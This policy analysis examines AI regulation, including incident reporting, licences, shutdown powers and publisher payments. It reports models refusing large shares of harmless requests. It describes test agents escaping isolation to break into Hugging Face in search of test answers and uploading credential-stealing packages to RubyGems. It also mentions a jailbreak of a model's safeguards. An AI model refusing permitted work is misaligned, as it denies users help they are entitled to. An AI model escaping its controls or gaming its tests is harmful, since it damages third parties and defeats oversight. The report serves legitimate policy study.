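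Refusing more often did not make models better at recognising danger. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of harmless requests in one subset of 60 trials. It was much worse than earlier versions at distinguishing these from the riskiest requests, and it did not catch more of the risky ones. Grok 4.20 was best at this distinction, although six models refused more overall. Even the riskiest version of each task described legitimate research, so answering one was not necessarily a mistake.

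Anthropic has also knowingly refused harmless requests. It launched Claude Fable 5 with filters that sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, an outside tester, recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company accepted these errors because misuse could be catastrophic and because waiting for better filters would have delayed the release by weeks or months. An update in August cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go there.

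This fits the prediction that competition has little effect where the possible harm is enormous. But Anthropic cited misuse, not lawsuits, as its reason, and a careful company might have done the same even if it faced no liability.

On more ordinary subjects, refusals seem to be falling. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused much less than earlier ones, though it tested for harmful responses and did not test harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics when tested without its extra filters.

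Progress has been uneven, however. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked models to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble, and left out Claude Opus 5.5 because it refused so often. In one task, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the certain outcome did. Two earlier Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, never refused. Refusals driven by fear of lawsuits wouldn't depend on the order of the options, so a badly tuned filter is the likelier cause.

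Denying biologists the best model is a side effect of preventing biological attacks, but needless refusals in cybersecurity could backfire. More attacks may succeed if defenders lose good tools while attackers use models that rarely refuse. Anthropic's filters on Fable 5.1 still block more defensive coding than those on Opus 5. Nobody has measured whether the harm from added attacks outweighs the benefit of the attacks that refusals prevent. Developers can reduce the harm by giving vetted professionals looser safeguards, as Anthropic does for some life scientists.

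### What developers have to report

California's SB 53, like the New York and Illinois laws, requires developers to report stolen model weights or loss of control of a model only if someone dies or is injured, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Deception by a model is reportable only if it materially increases catastrophic risk. A California State Assembly analysis says amendments narrowed some of the bill's categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

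Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the duty's value depends entirely on how regulators define that term. Lawmakers wrote the definition for finished AI products before they added rules for the underlying models. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. If "property" means physical objects, as the institute thinks it probably does, a cyberattack that only exposes data doesn't count.

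The European Commission's guidelines try to fix this by adding serious cybersecurity breaches, and so does the voluntary code of practice. Neither is binding on the courts. These are the likely answers for four kinds of event:

| Event | SB 53 | AI Act's own definition | Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent breaks into another company and nobody is hurt | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable | Probably reportable |
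| A thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt | Not reportable | Probably not reportable | Reportable |
| An agent escapes a test but does no damage | Only if it used deception that raises catastrophic risk | Not reportable | Unclear |
| A loss of control seriously injures someone | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable |

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. About 1,200 AI agents got around the controls meant to isolate them, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, gaining access to five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for answers to the test. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it did not learn that it had lost control until Hugging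 Face told it days later.

OpenAI then published a technical report in August, commissioned an independent one and informed the EU's AI Office. SB 53 probably did not require it to report the incident, because nobody was hurt. It was uncertain whether the EU's AI Act did, because the Act clearly applies only to models on the EU market, and the model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model while the incident was under way. The institute thinks this probably brought the whole incident under the Act.

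OpenAI would have had trouble keeping this attack secret, since the victim already knew about it. Its handling of other incidents is a better test of its willingness to report. In May its agents had flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of uploads, some of which tried to steal users' passwords or other credentials. The institute says OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health website.

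California sued OpenAI on 16 November under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The complaint says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

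OpenAI replied that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also objected that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge it said every major lab has found (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

The suit seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, though the court could count violations differently. Orders restricting how OpenAI tests its models could cost the company far more.

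Other developers could draw opposite conclusions from this case. OpenAI gave the state the figure of 80, and the state cited it in its lawsuit, so a cautious lawyer might advise a client not to keep such a count. But the state is also suing because OpenAI allegedly said too little, which is a reason to disclose more.

### When is it cheaper to stay quiet?

Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a developer $20 million in lawsuits and lost business. If it stays quiet and someone finds out, it pays the same $20 million plus a $1 million fine, the maximum under SB 53. Reporting is cheaper only if the chance of discovery is above

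20 ÷ 21 ≈ 95%

Hugging Face was likely to discover the attack on its own systems, but outsiders may never learn about an agent that escapes a test and does no damage. Raising the fine to $80 million would lower the cutoff to 20%. Keeping the fine at $1 million but protecting reports, so that reporting cost only $2 million, would lower the cutoff to about 10%.

A developer can also avoid the choice by not monitoring for incidents, since it can then honestly say it knew of no problem. The reporting duty would then backfire as a coverage rule does when it discourages developers from testing for dangerous capabilities. There is no direct evidence yet that SB 53 has had this effect.

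The institute recommends requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. It would also require them to report certain events whether or not anyone is hurt, including stolen weights, cyberattacks by a model acting on its own and a model getting around its developer's controls. Listing specific events would leave developers less room to interpret the rule narrowly, because an engineer can more easily tell whether an agent left its test environment than whether its behaviour "materially increased" catastrophic risk. Officials would receive more reports of trivial incidents, but even 80 reports a year from each large developer should be manageable.

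More reports would also give prosecutors and plaintiffs more evidence. The institute separately wants Congress to extend computer-crime law to developers whose recklessness leads to break-ins by their agents. That would give developers a reason to test more carefully, but it could also make it much riskier for them to report honestly.

### Can employees report what a company doesn't?

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and say OpenAI put its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with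 the outside evaluator METR, though he considered that communication part of his job. OpenAI says it did not dismiss the researchers for raising safety concerns.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages. OpenAI has good reason to control some information, such as details that would help someone steal a model. But the researchers also said they feared that the company's statements about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety, which could happen even if OpenAI had followed its rules.

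SB 53's whistleblower section might not have helped them. It forbids developers from punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It does not protect reports to an outside evaluator such as METR. The section covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem may have no protection under it. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Other employment laws may still apply.

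Lawmakers could add approved auditors and evaluators to the list, provided they keep what they learn confidential. A researcher could then check a concern with an expert before deciding whether to accuse an employer of breaking the law.

### What aviation does differently

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then created the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976.

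Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which can't punish them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. The FAA may not use these reports as evidence for a penalty. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record the violation. But it waives the fine or licence suspension if the person filed a report within ten days, the violation was inadvertent and the person had no other violation in the previous five years. Accidents, crimes and lack of competence are excluded. The system gives no immunity from lawsuits by victims.

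Removing names from reports would work less well for AI developers than for pilots. Thousands of pilots might have made a given mistake, but readers of a report about 700 agents attacking a website could quickly guess which of a few developers had written it. A confidential system could still let officials warn other developers about a weakness without publishing the report.

The pilots' system also protects individuals, while AI reporting laws apply to companies. The FAA's separate programme for airlines is a closer match. The FAA generally waives the fine for an inadvertent violation if the airline stops it at once, reports it before the FAA finds it, and fixes the cause. An AI version could cover harmless escapes from test environments, which are the incidents outsiders are least likely to discover. Companies would still face lawsuits over actual harm, as airlines do after a crash.

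Such a waiver probably would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, because it harmed another company. California also alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment anyway. If that is true, the FAA's requirement that a violation be inadvertent would have ruled out a waiver even if the break-in had harmed nobody.

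## Would licences, shutdown powers and payment duties drive AI away or out of sight?

Fines and lawsuits punish a developer after something goes wrong, but they leave it free to release any model it likes. A licence would let the government decide which models can be released. No American state requires one for frontier models yet, but California's November recommendations come close, because they would make developers meet state standards and submit to outside testing. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that Scott Wisor, an advocate who helped shape the Illinois law, wants outside evaluators to judge when a model is ready for release.

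Lawmakers may intend a licence to keep some models off the market. If a developer withdraws a model because it can't show that the model is safe, the licence has worked. Canada's news law, by contrast, depended on Meta continuing to carry news, so Meta's block defeated it for outlets that relied on Facebook.

Withdrawals can also mean that a licence is badly designed. Suppose ten developers each earn $50 million a year from one model in a country, and two of the models are dangerous. If applying for a licence costs $2 million and the dangerous models fail, the country keeps the eight safe ones. If applying costs $60 million, all ten developers leave. Both licences remove the dangerous models, so lawmakers should check whether safe models are leaving too, and should keep applications cheap and the safety standard strict.

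Even a well-designed state licence works best against harms that depend on local use, such as a companion chatbot hurting teenagers. It is less effective against attackers, who can run a withdrawn model elsewhere.

### Why AI products reach Europe late

The best evidence of AI companies withholding products comes from Europe. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the research organisation GovAI, covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK.

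GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, usually data protection law, especially the rules on training AI with personal data. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or limited language support. GovAI relied on public sources, so the companies' own explanations probably influenced these judgments.

Google launched AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results, in the United States in May 2024 and in some EU countries nine months later. Meta's chatbots took 18 months to reach the EU, and Meta left Europe out when it released its Llama 4 models. The companies say they were being careful about European law, but that may not be the full explanation. CEPA, an American think tank, reports that many European policymakers suspect them of delaying products to make a political point. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*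 quotes the consumer organisation BEUC and the privacy group noyb, which argue that developers should build products that respect users' safety and privacy.

These motives are hard to separate in the case of Siri AI, Apple's new assistant. In June 2026 Apple said it would not offer Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the EU, and blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to give competitors equal access. Apple said complying would give rival assistants direct access to users' data without essential protections. A European Commission spokesman replied that "absolutely nothing" in the law stopped Apple from launching, and that Apple had asked for an 18-month exemption, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). Both accounts could be true. The law allows Apple to launch Siri AI but not to give it an advantage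 over other assistants, and Apple may value that advantage as well as its users' privacy.

For language models, legal uncertainty seems to explain the delays better than protest does. GovAI found that delays became less common over time, and that none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in Europe in the first five months of 2026. The EU was rewriting its data and AI laws then, so a protest would have been especially useful. The delays also did less harm than one would infer from the 11% figure. Europeans waited 71 days to use Claude 3 Opus on Anthropic's website while it was the highest-ranked model, but European developers could build it into their own products from the start.

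GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delays. This is only mildly reassuring, because the Commission could not enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models until August 2026, after the data end.

Meta also stayed in Europe after refusing to sign the EU's code of practice. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, though he had an obvious interest in weaker rules. Meta can operate there without signing if it proves compliance another way, and it was one of the four companies that withheld nothing in early 2026.

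### Would a developer leave a single state?

A developer will leave a market if complying costs more than the market is worth to it, as Meta did with Canadian news. Dougherty reports that Illinois lawmakers estimate Illinois, California and New York make up about 40% of the American AI market, though they have about 20% of the population. If much of that 40% comes from companies with customers across the country, a developer that blocked users in the three states might lose closer to 20% of the market.

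Suppose a developer makes $4 billion a year in profit from American customers. The table compares a $5 million duty, such as a safety framework with an audit, with a licence that costs $300 million in testing and delays:

| Market | Yearly profit there | Leaves over a $5 million duty? | Leaves over a $300 million licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state with 4% of the market | $160 million | No | Yes |
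| Three states with 20% | $800 million | No | No |
| Three states with 40% | $1.6 billion | No | No |

One state acting alone could therefore lose the developer, while three states with a shared licence would probably keep it. But if each state required its own $300 million test, the total cost would be $900 million, and the developer would leave all three if together they were worth only $800 million to it. OpenAI told Illinois senators in April that it was open to the three states adopting "aligned frameworks", as you would expect from a company that wants to pay for compliance once.

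The way a law sets its fines also affects whether companies leave. The EU bases its maximum fine on worldwide revenue, so a developer with $50 billion in revenue could owe $1.5 billion even if it makes only $1 billion a year in profit in Europe. A ballot initiative proposed in California in 2026 would instead have capped fines at 20% of a company's revenue from California, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office. This gives a company with few customers there less reason to leave, but it hardly deters a company that does dangerous research in California and sells nothing there.

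Dean Ball would make the licence optional, so no developer would have to leave to escape the rules. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), government-approved private bodies certify developers that meet a higher standard of care, and certified developers can't be sued under tort law for harm caused by customers' misuse. But as with California's voluntary SB 813, a developer that expected to fail could decline to take part, so the scheme would work only if protection from lawsuits were worth more than the cost of meeting the standard.

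### What can a licence do when rivals are three months behind?

Some users will get round a withdrawal. Fortune (2025) reported that Europeans were using VPNs to reach blocked AI tools such as Sora, OpenAI's video generator. A VPN can't help if a developer withdraws a model everywhere, but people can download a different one.

The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. If an American licence took six months and that gap stayed the same, people could download an equally good Chinese model three months before the American one was licensed. The American developer could watch for misuse and close accounts, but nobody can do that for a model running on someone's own computer. FOSTA may have had a similar effect when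 the market for commercial sex moved overseas. A licence this slow could backfire if enough dangerous users switched.

The gap might grow, though. Some developers catch up by distilling a competitor's model, which they can't easily do before its release. A licence that delayed American models would then delay some foreign ones too.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, uses a mathematical model to compare the groups that lose time when a developer withholds a model. Sophisticated attackers, such as foreign governments and criminal organisations, may be able to steal the model, distil it or buy access through an intermediary. Many defenders, such as volunteers who maintain free software, can't. If a group takes an average of *a* years to get an adequate substitute, the chance that it has one after *t* years is

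1 − e^(−*t*/*a*)

In Commey's baseline, *a* is about 1.05 years for attackers and 1.43 years for defenders. After one year, attackers have a 61% chance of having a substitute and defenders have a 50% chance, so withholding the model has delayed defenders more.

This doesn't prove that the developer should release the model. Public release would also help less capable criminals who had little chance of finding a substitute, and nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model. Commey's averages are also assumptions. The simulations compare four policies, ranging from controlled access to open weights with few restrictions, and each performs best under some assumptions.

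One of the four policies gives selected defenders the model before its public release. A licence could require this, but the head start helps only if defenders finish their repairs before the release and before attackers find a substitute. Suppose repairs take three months on average and the public release comes after six. Under Commey's baseline assumption for attackers, the defenders have a 74% chance of finishing in time. If attackers need only three months on average to find a substitute, the chance falls to 49%.

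The lower figure may be too pessimistic. Raschka compared overall benchmark scores, and a Chinese model with a good score might still be worse at a particular kind of attack. Commey notes that a substitute may be good enough to find a software vulnerability but not to break into a system without help.

A domestic licence could allow a few months to fix weaknesses. It could make American developers protect their models against theft and test their agents more safely, and it could stop American companies from selling access to unlicensed foreign models. It could not keep a capability from a foreign government for long, or stop people from running a model they have already downloaded. Ball sees one benefit of regulating the frontier in that the government learns early what many more people will soon be able to do.

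### Models that only the developer uses

If developers need a licence only to release a model, they have a reason to keep their best models for themselves. Suppose approval takes six months and a developer finishes a new model every four. By the time the public can use one model, the developer's staff will have been using its successor for two months. Outsiders would know less about the most capable models, which could still harm them. OpenAI did not intend to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, so a licence for public release would not have covered it.

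California's SB 53 avoids part of this problem because large developers must also assess the risks of models they use only internally. They must send the state's emergency services office a summary of their own assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. But officials see only these summaries, and SB 53 doesn't let them stop a developer from using a model.

The California ballot initiative had a stronger trigger. According to the California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026), developers would have had to notify a new state commission before expanding an AI system's capabilities, and the commission could sometimes have delayed the expansion. This would have covered internal models. But Ball points out that developers update their models almost weekly. The commission might have received constant notices,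 or a developer might have presented one large improvement as 20 small updates.

The state's November recommendations include testing models during training. This is the most direct solution, because a developer couldn't postpone the test by postponing the release. It would also give outsiders earlier access to valuable secrets, so the testers would need very good security.

### Limits on AI that designs AI

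California's proposed cap on recursive self-improvement would restrict research. The Governor of California's summary limits the term to AI that works "without human input". If a law used those words, a developer might comply on paper by having an engineer approve every change. An engineer who approved 400 changes in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each. A limit on the computing power used for automated research would be harder to evade. If developers disclosed how much they use, as recommended, it would help officials set that limit.

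A research cap could also hurt a developer far more than an audit would, because slower research might make it lose its lead. If the cap covered only research done in California, the developer could move that work to Texas and keep selling to Californians. California could apply the cap to any company that sells there, but courts might not let it control research done elsewhere. Congress could cap research nationwide, but Chinese developers would still be free to continue.

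The case for a cap is that no developer wants to slow down alone, and a cap on every developer would remove the fear that competitors would race ahead. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and several industry leaders endorsed the idea, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026). Their support makes developers less likely to leave over a cap, but endorsing a slowdown is easier than accepting a particular limit. A federal cap seems unlikely for now, since President Trump has called the demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy".

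### The June 2026 shutdown

The federal government has already used something close to a shutdown power. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic had no time to check its customers' nationalities, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the national security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration of the technique, which found a few minor, known software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic, other public models could find them without any special technique. *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced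 AI* (Siddiqui, 2026) names OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as one such model.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let more than a hundred companies and some government agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026). The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (Kanchwala) reports that the company had added a filter to block attempts to exploit the weakness.

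The shutdown took effect within hours because customers reached both models through services that Anthropic could switch off. It would not have worked on an open-weight model or a stolen copy. According to Anthropic, the order also didn't stop the company's American employees from using the models internally.

Suppose a shutdown like this costs a developer and its customers $30 million a day, or $540 million over 18 days. If it would prevent an attack that does $50 billion in damage, it is worth ordering when the chance of the attack is above

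0.54 ÷ 50 ≈ 1.1%

But if attackers could use a different model nine times out of ten, the shutdown would prevent only a tenth of the expected damage, and the cutoff would rise to about 11%. Officials should therefore check what other models can do before shutting one down. If Anthropic's account is right, the June order failed this test. The government may have known more than it told the company. But the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so outsiders had reason to wonder whether the order was only about the flaw.

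The order also cut off Europeans, and GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now limit their access to frontier AI more than European regulation does.

### Would developers hide problems to avoid a shutdown?

A developer that reports a dangerous flaw may be giving officials a reason to shut its model down. In the earlier example, with a $1 million fine for hiding a $20 million incident, reporting was cheaper only above a 95% chance of discovery. Now suppose officials might also order a shutdown that costs the developer $300 million. The effect depends on whom they shut down:

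| Officials' policy | Average cost of reporting | Average cost if discovered hiding it | Reporting is cheaper if the chance of discovery is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 20% chance of shutdown either way | $80 million | $81 million | 99% |
| A 20% chance after a report, certain after hiding | $80 million | $321 million | 25% |
| No shutdown after a report, certain after hiding | $20 million | $321 million | 6% |

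A shutdown power can therefore make developers either less candid or much more candid. California's recommendations are closer to the last row than the first, because the state would step in when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system itself. Companies would also need verified plans for shutting down their own models. A developer that reported a flaw and switched off the model until it had a fix would have little to fear from the state, though it would still lose sales while the model was off.

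Officials need to be candid too. A letter without details gives a developer little help in fixing a flaw and leaves other developers unable to check their models for the same weakness. A shutdown law could require officials to give the developer their reasons in confidence, let a judge review the order within days, and make the order expire unless officials renew it.

### Should AI companies pay publishers?

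Laws that make AI companies pay publishers would most resemble the news-payment laws, because publishers get no fee if a company stops using their work. Developers copy articles to train their models, and many chatbots also look up recent articles to answer questions.

The EU lets developers mine published text unless its owner opts out. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) explains that the AI Act also requires developers to have a policy for respecting opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training data, but neither duty requires payment. In the United States, courts decide case by case whether training is fair use, and they have reached different conclusions.

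The European Parliament's legal affairs committee adopted proposals in January 2026 for full transparency and fair payment when generative AI uses copyrighted work, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The EU is also reviewing its copyright directive. In Canada, a deal between Meta and publishers could include licences for AI use.

The case for payment is stronger for chatbots than it was for links. A link gives readers a reason to visit the newspaper, while a chatbot's answer may give them everything they wanted. Publishers still pay for the reporting, and if they can't afford it, chatbots will have less reliable news to draw on. Opting out protects a publisher's articles but earns it nothing. Publishers also have trouble negotiating a price because, as *Governing Copyright Responsibly* finds, the training summaries meet regulators' needs better than those of the people who would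 act on them.

Publishers might benefit if an AI company stopped using their articles. Suppose chatbots send publishers readers worth $5 million a year, but cost them $25 million a year because other people read the chatbot's answer and don't visit the publisher's site. If a payment law makes the chatbots stop using news, publishers could end up $20 million a year better off without receiving a fee.

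That assumes all the lost readers come back. After Meta blocked news in Canada, researchers found no evidence that people looked for it elsewhere. If only a tenth of the lost revenue returned, publishers would gain $2.5 million and lose $5 million, so the law would backfire. With these numbers, publishers need at least a fifth to return to break even. A regulator could help measure the real share by hiding news from a random sample of a social network's users.

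If a duty to pay for training applies only to training done in the EU, developers can train elsewhere. If it applies to every model sold there, they may delay releases. Rules on training data have already caused many of the delays that GovAI found. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) warns that overly rigid copyright rules could make advanced models even harder to get.

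Lawmakers could reduce both risks by extending a charge like Australia's 2026 news levy to AI companies, whether or not they use news. At Australia's rate of 2.5% of revenue, a developer that makes $200 million in profit on $1 billion in revenue in a country would owe $25 million. It would have no reason to drop news and little reason to leave. But a company that gives its model away would owe almost nothing, even if it had trained the model on the same news articles.
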